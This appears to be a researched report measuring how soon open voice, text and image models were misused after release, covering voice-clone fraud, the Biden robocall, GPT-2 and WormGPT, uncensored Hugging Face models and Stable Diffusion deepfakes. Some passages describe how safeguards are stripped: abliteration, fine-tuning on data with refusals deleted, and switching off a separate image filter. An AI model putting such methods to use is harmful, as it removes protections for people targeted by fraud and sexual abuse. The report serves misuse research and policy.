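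If a person imitated the voice, the case has no lag because no model was involved. Jemine's code was released too late to be used in this fraud, but it may well have helped later fraudsters. More than 52,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the project by October 2024. Recorded Future describes a fraud in early 2020 in which a caller with a cloned voice persuaded a bank manager in Hong Kong to authorise transfers of about $35 million. *Beware* (Alsever, 2021) describes a pharmaceutical company that lost $200,000 in February 2021 after its finance chief heard a voicemail in the chief executive's voice. Neither account identifies the program used, so neither case can be used to calculate a lag for Jemine's code.

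### When criminals began to discuss it

Recorded Future searched its archive of criminal forums and found references from January 2015 to voice-changing software, which disguises the speaker's voice but does not copy any particular person's. The first post to treat voice cloning as a new method of attack appeared on 24 August 2019, in a thread by "Mister_X" on XSS, a Russian-language forum.

The post came 60 to 90 days after Jemine released his code, so the release may have prompted it, but Mister_X could also have got the idea from the news. The Wall Street Journal article cannot have been the source, because it appeared six days after the post. However, the BBC had already publicised Symantec's cases, and according to The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019), Israel's cyber authority had warned about imitated executives in July.

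Criminals had probably already carried out at least three of the suspected frauds by the time of this post. Discussion on Dread began before misuse, but forum talk can also start afterwards, perhaps because the first people to commit a new kind of fraud have good reason not to advertise it. From September 2019, forum users discussed cloning mainly as an addition to other tricks, such as faked caller numbers and automated dialling. They began to discuss it as a method of fraud in its own right in early 2022.

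### ElevenLabs was misused within a week

ElevenLabs (2023) announced the public test version of its voice service on 23 January 2023. The service could clone a voice from a short sample, and at first anyone could use it for free without giving a name.

The following Sunday, users of the message board 4chan posted clips of cloned celebrity voices saying hateful things. In one, a copy of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Cox, a reporter at Motherboard, found that a post with many of the clips included a link to the ElevenLabs service. On Monday the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" but did not name any. AI Incident Database's *Celebrities' Deepfake Voices Abused with Malicious Intent* dates the incident to that day, 30 January. Some clips were merely silly, but those that attributed racist speech to real people without their consent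 were clearly harassment.

The lag from the public launch is thus six days at most. It may be shorter, since an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database suggests that general access opened only that weekend. The lag is longer if counted from the first access by any outsider, because ElevenLabs had already given the service to early testers, including publishers and YouTube creators. There is no report of misuse by those testers, and misuse appeared once anonymous strangers could sign up.

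ElevenLabs, unlike Jemine, could respond to misuse. It said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and it soon required payment details for cloning. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) reported that free open-source programs could do the same job, and that the Associated Press had used a free online model to imitate two film actors within minutes. But Recorded Future tested several alternatives and found them markedly more robotic. It also saw criminals selling paid ElevenLabs accounts, and others offering to clone voices for a fee. The payment requirement probably deterred casual pranksters more than fraudsters.

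### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of households received a recorded message in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a magician named Paul Carpenter to make the recording. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that Carpenter showed journalists how he had made it with ElevenLabs and said that making it took about 20 minutes.

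The call came 363 days after the public launch. The delay had little to do with the technology, since people had already used the service to fake Biden's speech in early 2023. A doctored video in which he appeared to attack transgender people drew hundreds of thousands of views that February. Kramer's scheme depended on an election, and New Hampshire's primary happened to fall a year after the launch.

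The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller numbers. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). These legal outcomes do not affect the date of the calls or the identification of the software.

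### Open voice models and the withdrawal of VibeVoice

Investigators could connect these cases to ElevenLabs because Carpenter explained what he had done and 4chan users had posted a link. The company also had records of its users, which the developer of an open model lacks, and listeners can seldom tell which program produced a voice on the telephone. Misuse of open voice models is therefore likely to be under-recorded compared with misuse of hosted ones. By April 2024, Coqui's free speech-synthesis library supported three open models that can clone voices, XTTS, Bark and Tortoise, and Coqui advertised Bark's cloning as "unconstrained".

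VibeVoice is an exception, because its developer reported the misuse. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published the model on 25 August 2025. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code.

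If those uses harmed or deceived someone, the lag is at most 11 days. Microsoft did not describe any act or victim. It had intended the model for research only and advised against commercial use, so its phrase could cover an unauthorised advertisement as well as a fraud. But it also cited "responsible use of AI", which suggests something worse than an advertisement, and few companies would withdraw a prominent release over a breach of research terms. Misuse within 11 days is therefore likely, but there is not yet a documented case of VibeVoice misuse with a date.

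The withdrawal had limited effect. In 2026 Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and in August of that year an account that did not belong to Microsoft offered a larger version on Hugging Face, as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. Microsoft was more careful with its next open speech generator, a smaller real-time model published in December 2025. It supplied the voices as ready-made embeddings, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and told users who wanted a different voice to contact its team (Microsoft, 2025).

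## How soon were open text models misused?

The earliest well-attested misuse of an open text model was by a business student, who passed two courses with essays mostly written by GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. A reporter published his account by April 2020, less than 15 months after OpenAI released the model's first version. For GPT-J, which came out in 2021, the lag depends on the definition of misuse. It is at most 17 months if a bot that flooded a message board with racist posts counts, but could be as long as two and a half years if only a product made for criminals counts. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its limited release in February 2023. Within two years, people were publishing hundreds of uncensored models a month, but these models are much easier to date than what people did with them.

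### Why generated text is hard to trace

A language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The program then uses a sampling rule to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training fits these probabilities to a large collection of human writing. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters.

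Generated text is made of the same words as any other text, so it lacks the visual flaws, such as a smudged cheek or a missing earring, that can give away a generated portrait. In OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) tested several programs for telling generated text from human writing. When half the samples were human-written, a simple detector was right about 88 per cent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent for the largest. Their best detector reached about 95 per cent.

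Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for finding machine-written posts on a website. Suppose one post in a thousand is machine-written and the detector classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. Out of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so 98 per cent of the flagged posts would be false positives. OpenAI thought that a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The difficulty of detection is one reason why most of the early cases below became known only when the person responsible talked about them.

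### GPT-2's four releases

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published the weights in four steps. The last came in the week before 11 November, according to Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

| Parameters | Published | Readers' credibility score (out of 10) |
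|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not given |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 4 to 10 November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that OpenAI gave early access to. OpenAI cited the small difference in scores between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the largest version.

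OpenAI divided potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded and highly skilled groups such as those working for governments.

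To find the first two kinds, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They treated public discussion as an early sign of private development. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence, and built their own demonstrations.

The monitors found people discussing misuse, mainly spam and phishing (messages that trick the recipient into giving up passwords or money). A few announced explicit plans. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by the May release. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the monitors saw none of them write code. In November OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

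This finding applied to the lower two tiers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the top tier was hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to it. They also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say for what purpose.

The partners studied GPT-2's capabilities rather than its actual use. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. The Cornell researchers found that readers often noticed errors in generated news stories but explained them away because the stories were plausible. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this work provided evidence of plausibility and performance,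 and only the monitoring could have provided evidence of observed use.

OpenAI had said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 might change its plans for the largest one. It found none and released the largest version. Any staged release raises the question of how much a quiet period, in this case nine months, should reassure the developer.

### The first people to deceive someone with GPT-2

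At least one person used GPT-2 on an unsuspecting institution before the final release. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version on earlier public comments about health policy. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, his program submitted 1,001 comments to a US government website collecting views on changes to Idaho's Medicaid scheme, making up 55 per cent of all the comments received. In a separate survey, 108 people tried to tell the generated comments from the others and were right 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

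Weiss stopped once his comments were in the majority and then formally withdrew them. Technology Science, which published his study, dates it to 18 December. Like the letters to state legislators, the study was a demonstration on people who had not agreed to take part. It came eight to nine months after the first release and showed that the smallest GPT-2 was already good enough to overwhelm a public consultation.

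Another experiment comes closer to misuse. In *NotRealNews.net*, Dantuluri recalls fine-tuning the same small model on hundreds of thousands of news articles and using it to fill a network of invented news sites. He ran the model on free computing time from eight Google accounts and served the pages from four Raspberry Pis, hobbyist computers the size of a bank card. Over seven months the sites linked to one another and, by his count, received 12 million impressions on Facebook, Reddit and Hacker News. An impression means only that a link appeared on someone's screen, but he also reports that people shared stories about local politics in Facebook groups, mostly because of the headline and picture.

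Dantuluri says the project tested whether a small model could spread fake news cheaply, and that he later removed the sites from search engines over safety concerns. Unlike Weiss, he let invented stories circulate for months among people who apparently believed them. If his account is accurate, he deceived real people, whatever his motive. He dates the work to 2019 but doesn't say which months. If all seven months fell within that year, the sites were running by the start of June, while OpenAI was still looking for misuse. One man's recollection is too weak to date the first misuse, but it is a good reason to doubt that there was no misuse to find.

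The student's case is a better example of early misuse. Futurism's *This Grad Student Used a Neural Network to Write His Papers* is an interview with Tiago, who was finishing a master's degree in business. He got the idea from an article about a journalist at *The Economist* who had entered a GPT-2 essay in a student competition, so a demonstration led directly to a misuse. Because he had no technical background, he could not do the same until he used TalkToTransformer, a website that let anyone run GPT-2 in a browser.

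Tiago wrote an outline with one opening sentence for each paragraph. He pasted each sentence into the website and generated continuations until one seemed believable to him. Words like "innovation" and "synergy" made the results sound more like a business course. He cut unfinished quotations and some of the false claims. He submitted essays like this in two courses, and both passed, though he thought he was "one of the worst ones that did pass".

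This counts as mild misuse because he deceived his examiners. He remained anonymous but gave Futurism copies of the essays. OpenAI's timeline dates the website to May 2019, and Neatorama's *Using A Text Writing Algorithm To Create Your Essay* (2020) had covered the interview by 24 April 2020, so he wrote the essays between those dates. The lag from the first GPT-2 release is between 62 and 448 days. The lag from the 1.5-billion-parameter version could be negative, since he may have finished the essays before that version came out.

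OpenAI was unlikely to learn of any of these cases by monitoring extremist and criminal forums, because students who use a model to pass a course have no reason to discuss it there.

### Two later searches

Two groups of researchers later looked for machine-written text, one on Twitter and one in scientific journals, and neither found a proven misuse of GPT-2. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) collected tweets from 23 bots that imitated particular people. Ten of the bots used GPT-2 and accounted for 3,711 of the tweets. The paper reported "still no misuse episode" involving such texts on social media. However, it included only accounts whose profiles or associated code mentioned automatic text generation, and anyone using GPT-2 to deceive people would presumably not have mentioned it.

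Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, investigated odd wording in scientific papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "irregular timberland" for "random forest", a statistical method. Many of these papers had appeared in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. Of these, 81 per cent scored above 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3 per cent of a much larger sample from the same publisher.

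The researchers also tested whether something other than GPT-2 could produce such scores. They took 50 abstracts from respected mathematics journals, none of which had scored above 0.9, and used Google to translate them into Chinese and back. After translation, 20 per cent scored above 0.9, as did 36 per cent of 50 abstracts translated from a Chinese journal. The detector was evidently reacting to machine translation as well as to GPT-2. Translation alone does not seem to explain a figure of 81 per cent, but the wording suggests a cruder tool than GPT-2. A phrase like "irregular timberland" looks like the work of a program that swaps words for synonyms, and Cabanac and colleagues found free websites that produced similar gibberish. Some of these papers were clearly fraudulent, with stolen images and references to articles that do not exist, but their text probably came from such a program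 rather than from GPT-2.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, private and offered the model as a hosted service from June 2020. In one of the earliest documented misuses, later that year, a bot using GPT-3 posed as a human on one of Reddit's most popular forums and posted heavily for more than a week before someone caught it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The misuse therefore appeared at most seven months after release.

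The operator apparently accessed the model through an application called Philosophy AI rather than directly from OpenAI. The AI Incident Database classifies the harm as unintentional. The harm from the worst posts may have been, but somebody must have set the bot up to pass as a person.

This may have been quicker than the first misuse of GPT-2, but the ranges overlap, so we can't be sure. In both cases, the person responsible used an application that handled most of the technical work.

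### GPT-J, GPT-4chan and WormGPT

The volunteer research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, in 2021. Two very different projects could each count as its first notable misuse. Because the release is dated only to the year, the time from release to each project can only be given as a wide range.

| Clock stops when | Date | Months after GPT-J's release |
|---|---|---|
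| GPT-4chan floods a message board | by 8 June 2022 | at most 17 |
| WormGPT goes on sale to criminals | June 2023 | 17 to 30 |
| A security company reports on WormGPT | July 2023 | 18 to 31 |

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning YouTuber, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a language model (usually identified as GPT-J) on millions of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The resulting bot produced about 15,000 toxic and racist posts in 24 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022).

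It seems reasonable to count Kilcher's bot as a misuse, though one without an identifiable victim. He released it on a public forum, among real readers, and its posts were abusive by design, which is closer to harassment than anything Weiss did. His defenders could call this a demonstration, and it is hard to say what harm another 15,000 posts did on a board full of racist ones. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, they caused "significant harm to online communities", but the summary identifies nobody who was harmed.

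The chatbot WormGPT looks like a more obvious case, since its seller advertised it for crime. The seller offered it on HackForums, an English-language site with a busy trade in hacking tools, as a version of ChatGPT that would do "all sorts of illegal stuff". Licences cost between €500 and €5,000. SC Media's *Crimeware tool WormGPT* reports that it was first promoted on criminal forums in June 2023. The security company SlashNext got access and asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of the company's report, describes the email as "remarkably persuasive".

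SlashNext's email was a demonstration, and the company did not identify any victim. The best evidence of actual misuse comes from a Krebs on Security (2023) interview with the main developer, Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais claimed about 200 paying customers and said he had begun to block requests about ransomware, financial crime and other subjects because customers were trying to use the service for them. Some of them very probably succeeded, but there is no date for a first attack. The product went on sale in June 2023, which is not quite the same as a first misuse.

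The evidence that WormGPT was built on GPT-J is also weaker than the many articles repeating the claim suggest. SlashNext stated it without giving evidence. Morais told Krebs that WormGPT had used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J since its launch, but he would not discuss where its models came from. No outsider has published an examination of the weights. In the same interview, Morais maintained that WormGPT performed no differently from ChatGPT with its safety rules bypassed, which would be surprising for a small model from 2021. But as the seller, he had little reason to invent a connection with an old and modest model, so GPT-J is a plausible basis for WormGPT, even though his word is the only evidence.

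SC Media reported that WormGPT had been in development since 2021, but it probably misread SlashNext's statement that WormGPT used GPT-J, "which was developed in 2021". Morais's history fits a later start, since in August 2022 he was selling a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes.

Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found several imitators on four criminal forums, with names like EvilGPT and DarkGPT, and users who suspected that some of them were scams. A fake chatbot would defraud the criminals who bought it, but it might not contain a language model at all.

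### LLaMA and the spread of uncensored models

Meta offered LLaMA only to approved applicants, so the lag before misuse is counted from the model's leak in early March 2023. It was much more capable than GPT-J. Meta openly released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied what people made from open models of this kind. They searched Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, for "uncensored" models, which lack proper safeguards against producing harmful content. They could not test every model because the site had about 700,000 language models in June 2024 and each took at least ten minutes to install. Installation alone would have taken one computer 13 years.

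Instead, Lin and colleagues traced models to the models and data they were built from. A model's download page often lists the original model and the data used to fine-tune it. The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, had no information on whether the model had safeguards, but it listed a training set known to contain harmful material. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, along with 1,309 sets of training data. They then built a network linking each item to those it derived from.

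They had labelled 1,218 of the models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, and trained a neural network to extend the labels to the rest. It first turns each item's description into a list of numbers, *h*. For an item *v* it then computes a new list from those of its neighbours *u*:

*h′ᵥ* = Σ *αᵥᵤ W hᵤ*

Here *W* is a table of trained weights, and the attention weight *αᵥᵤ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much neighbour *u* contributes to *h′ᵥ*. The program predicts the label from *h′ᵥ*, so it can use a model's relatives to classify it even when the model's own page is uninformative. In tests on labelled models, 98.9 per cent of its classifications were correct, compared with 74.2 per cent for a simple keyword search.

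The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 of them, and the models complied without a refusal 69 per cent of the time. A comparison group of 22 censored models complied 23 per cent of the time.

The total of 11,598 overstates the number of separate tools built for crime. About three-quarters are compressed copies of other models, stored with less precise numbers so that they run on cheaper computers. The total also includes plain models that nobody trained to refuse requests. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release from the French company Mistral. The second most liked, r1-1776, is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity altered to answer questions censored in China.

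Deliberately altered models number in the low thousands. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 that developers had trained or fine-tuned on unsuitable data. Some was openly toxic, and some was ordinary conversation from which a script had deleted every refusal by searching for phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". Another 744 were mergers, which combine the weights of several models.

A further 548 came from a newer method called abliteration. When a model refuses a request, the numbers passing between its layers shift in a characteristic direction. Abliteration finds and removes that direction, so the model can no longer represent a refusal. The method requires no further training, and several ready-made scripts for it are available.

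Of the 5,294 models in the collection with a configuration file, 2,820 used Meta's Llama architecture, 1,158 used Mistral's and 553 used that of Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Not all of the 2,820 descend from Meta's models, because other developers have used the architecture with their own weights. The timing also suggests that LLaMA contributed to the growth in uncensored models. The number of new ones began to rise in April 2023, the month after the leak, and went from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. Llama 2 cannot have started the rise, because it came out three months later.

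Lin and colleagues date the first 36 models on their list, including GPT-J, to 2 March 2022. GPT-J was already public by then, and it would be very unusual for 36 models to launch on one day, so the date is probably a default in Hugging Face's records. For models that old, the site's dates can't be used to measure the time between release and first misuse.

### What the uncensored models are used for

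Lin and colleagues also looked for services that ran on uncensored models, since publishing such a model is not itself a misuse. They identified 52 websites by reading settings pages and user discussions and by monitoring network traffic. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling, with some offering more than one. The most popular uncensored model, used by 18 of the sites, was MythoMax-L2-13b, a descendant of Llama 2.

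Most of this falls outside the definition of misuse used here, because an adult who exchanges sexual fantasies with a program does not deceive, harass or attack anyone. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, is a more serious case. Users supplied it with scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The company prohibited such scenarios and began to remove them, but some users got round the rules, for instance by having an adult character play a "baby daughter".

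Muah.AI also shows how hard it is to measure the time between a model's release and its misuse through such a service. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that reported paying for membership since September 2023. They identified two uncensored models behind the service, a version of Mistral's model and a version of Llama 3, which the company had renamed "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Meta did not publish Llama 3 until April 2024, so the early subscribers must have been using a different model. The service adopted its Llama 3 version some time between that month and the study's publication in 2025. More expensive memberships included DeepSeek R1, an open model released in January 2025, so the service adopted it within a year. Neither adoption date shows when a user first produced abusive material with that model.

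The trade on criminal forums has moved away from the WormGPT business model. When Krebs published his interview in August 2023, one reader asked why anyone would pay for the service when a web search turned up a dozen free uncensored models. Lin and colleagues later searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for products like WormGPT on one's own computer, and they recommended 60 different models in total.

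## How soon were open image and video models misused?

Users of the message board 4chan were probably making sexual images of celebrities with Stable Diffusion before Stability AI officially released it. They had a leaked copy of the weights, and one incident database dates their images to 17 August 2022, five days before the release. No misuse of an open text model became known as quickly. One reason is that people who make such images tend to share them, and the face identifies the victim. The abuse of private individuals is harder to date. Researchers have measured how much people use later open video models for sexual content, but they have not dated a first victim.

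### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. During training, an algorithm takes a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it. If *x₀* is the original picture and *ε* is the noise, the mixture at step *t* is

*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x₀* + √(1 − *aₜ*) · *ε*

Here *aₜ* is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises, so the early mixtures are nearly clean and the last ones are nearly pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between that estimate and the true *ε*.

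To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and a text prompt. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, the program removes part of it, and these two steps repeat until a picture matching the text remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which greatly reduces the computing needed. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, it needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and took a few seconds per picture, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer.

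The filter that came with the model was easy to disable because it is a separate program. It checks each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as unwanted, but the generator works just as well without it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter's settings as easy to adjust.

Removing sexual pictures from the training data is a stronger safeguard because it affects what the weights can produce. Someone who wants such pictures has to fine-tune the model on new examples first.

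### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stability AI released the model in steps, beginning with a hosted test on the chat service Discord. By the time of the launch announcement, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. With the announcement, the company let approved researchers download the weights. ActuIA, a French technology publication, dates the announcement to 10 August and puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. Somebody then leaked the researchers' version, which was almost identical to the later public one but had slightly less training.

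| Date in 2022 | Event | Days from official release |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 August | Hosted test on Discord | more than 12 before |
| 10 August | Approved researchers can download the weights | −12 |
| 17 August | 4chan users make sexual images of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database | −5 |
| 22 August | Official release of the weights | 0 |
| 24 August | Reddit bans three forums | 2 |

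Stability AI confirmed the release date in an anniversary post a year later. The date of the leak is less certain. Solaiman puts it 12 days after the first hosted access, which must mean the Discord test. Counting from the researchers' release would put the leak on 22 August, the day of the public release, but Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in an essay written later that year, place it "a few days earlier". If people had the weights by 17 August, the Discord test must have begun by the 5th, which is plausible given how many testers there were on the 10th.

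The evidence for the date of the first misuse is thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August but cites a single TechCrunch article and does not explain the choice of date, which could be that of the leak rather than of the first image. ActuIA also reports that 4chan users made nude images of public figures with the leaked model, but does not give a date. A leak "a few days" before the release could have happened on the 18th or 19th, which would make the database's date slightly too early. Misuse probably began before the official release, but how many days before is uncertain.

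The evidence from just after the release is firmer. Baio (2022), in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, wrote that two days after the release Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. He presumed the reason was a rush of fake nudes of famous women. This is supported by a notice on one of the forums, in which Reddit cited its rule against non-consensual intimate media. OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) has the same date, 24 August, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little to Baio's account.

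These images count as misuse rather than demonstrations because users made them for their own purposes and shared them, and they showed real women who had not consented. The lag for Stable Diffusion is therefore about minus five days if the database's date is right, or at most two days based only on the Reddit bans. Measured from the leak, the lag is at most a week using the database's date, because nobody outside the project could download the weights before 10 August.

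### From celebrities to private individuals

Stable Diffusion could imitate famous faces from the start because its training data contained many captioned pictures of them. The data contained few or no such pictures of most private people, so a prompt with a private person's name usually produces someone else's face.

DreamBooth removed this obstacle in September 2022. It fine-tunes a model to link a made-up word to one person's face, so the word works in a prompt much as a celebrity's name does. Other techniques could replace part of an existing photograph, such as the clothing, with generated material.

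There is good evidence that abuse of private individuals then grew, but it does not include a first case. Kamachee and colleagues cite the security company ActiveFence, which found that the number of online threads about making intimate images of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. They also cite Graphika's count of more than 24 million visitors to 34 services offering synthetic intimate images in September 2023, a year after DreamBooth came out. Neither figure is tied to a particular model. Successors to DeepNude had been in use since 2019, so some of this abuse may have involved older software. The lag between release and the first abuse of a private individual could be a few weeks or most of a year.

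Private individuals seldom appear among the fine-tuned models that people share publicly. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, examined "LoRAs", small files of extra weights that specialise an image generator. Of the sexual LoRAs made to depict a particular person, 98.6 per cent depicted female celebrities, and there were 492 different targets. The study suggests that celebrities are easier to model because so many photographs of them are available. Demand probably matters too, since thousands of strangers may want a file for a famous singer, while somebody who targets a classmate has little reason to publish one. Counts of shared models are therefore a poor guide to how many private individuals are victims.

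Shared models are also hard to remove. Civitai, the most popular site for sharing sexual image and video models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users soon archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that sites focus on blocking such models before publication, because deleting them afterwards achieves little.

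### Abuse images of children

In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual abuse images of children from the internet, published a report on how offenders were using AI to make such images. Kamachee and colleagues cite it to support their view that open models are a key driver of this abuse. The report came out between 132 and 496 days after the official release of Stable Diffusion. The first such images must be older than the report, so the lag was at most 496 days. It may have been far shorter, because offenders hide this material and the adult equivalent appeared within days.

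Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. In December 2023, about 16 months after the model's public release, a researcher named Thiel found that the collection included real abuse images. LAION, the group behind the collection, published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one.

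Reports later grew rapidly. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though Kamachee and colleagues note that these also cover other kinds of exploitation, including written guides to grooming children. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of abuse in 2025 as in 2024 (a rise of 26,362 per cent). An increase that large usually means the starting number was small, and the figure counts only videos that analysts discovered. Europol also announced 25 arrests in early 2025, in an international operation against one online community with hundreds of members.

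### DALL-E 2 and the effect of filtered training data

OpenAI published its paper on DALL-E 2 on 13 April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion came out. It removed explicit images from the training data, blocked prompts that named famous people, checked the generated images and made users wait for access. Casper and his co-authors knew of no clear case of anyone getting pornography out of DALL-E 2, though they found posts by people who had tried clever prompts and failed, often losing their accounts.

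Researchers later got some sexual content past DALL-E 2's safeguards, but only as a demonstration. Kamachee and colleagues still know of no "successful, scalable" use of the model to make intimate images of particular people. Isolated cases may have occurred, and because the finding covers only sexual images, DALL-E 2 may well have been misused in other ways. For sexual deepfakes at scale, the lag is known only to be at least several years.

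However, much of that time is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not drop the waiting list until late September 2022, and by then anyone could download Stable Diffusion. People who wanted to make fake nudes had little reason to try to get around DALL-E 2's filters when they could use a free program without them. The four months before August are more informative because there was no comparable open model, but relatively few people had access to DALL-E 2 then.

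Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that, despite the clean record, OpenAI shares responsibility for what people did with imitations of DALL-E 2, because the model proved that such a system was possible and the paper explained much of how to build one. On this view the lag should be measured from the paper, which puts the 4chan images 126 days later. Stability AI named both DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen as influences, but Stable Diffusion was built on earlier work on diffusion models by researchers in Munich and at the company Runway. Without the DALL-E 2 paper, an open model of this kind would probably have arrived somewhat later.

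OpenAI used so many safeguards at once that DALL-E 2's record can't show which of them mattered. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is more useful because Stability AI published its weights but first removed adult pictures from the training data. It came out in November 2022, three months after the original, and according to Fortune (2023), the change followed reports that users were making nude pictures of celebrities. Users complained, and Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual content with its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023.

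Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations by counting the variants on Civitai that carried a sexual-content label.

| Model | Training data filtered for adult content | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | no | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200 between the first generation and the second, but this exaggerates the filter's direct effect, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The ratios imply that non-sexual variants also fell, from roughly 75,000 to about 900. Sexual variants fell by a little more than half relative to non-sexual ones. The filter may have caused some of the general decline; one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it could not generate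 sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

Labels of this kind are broad. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted only variants explicitly designed for sexual content. These made up 3.7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, but almost a tenth of the downloads analysed on Hugging Face, more than 400,000 a month. Neither figure separates variants that depict invented people from those that depict real ones.

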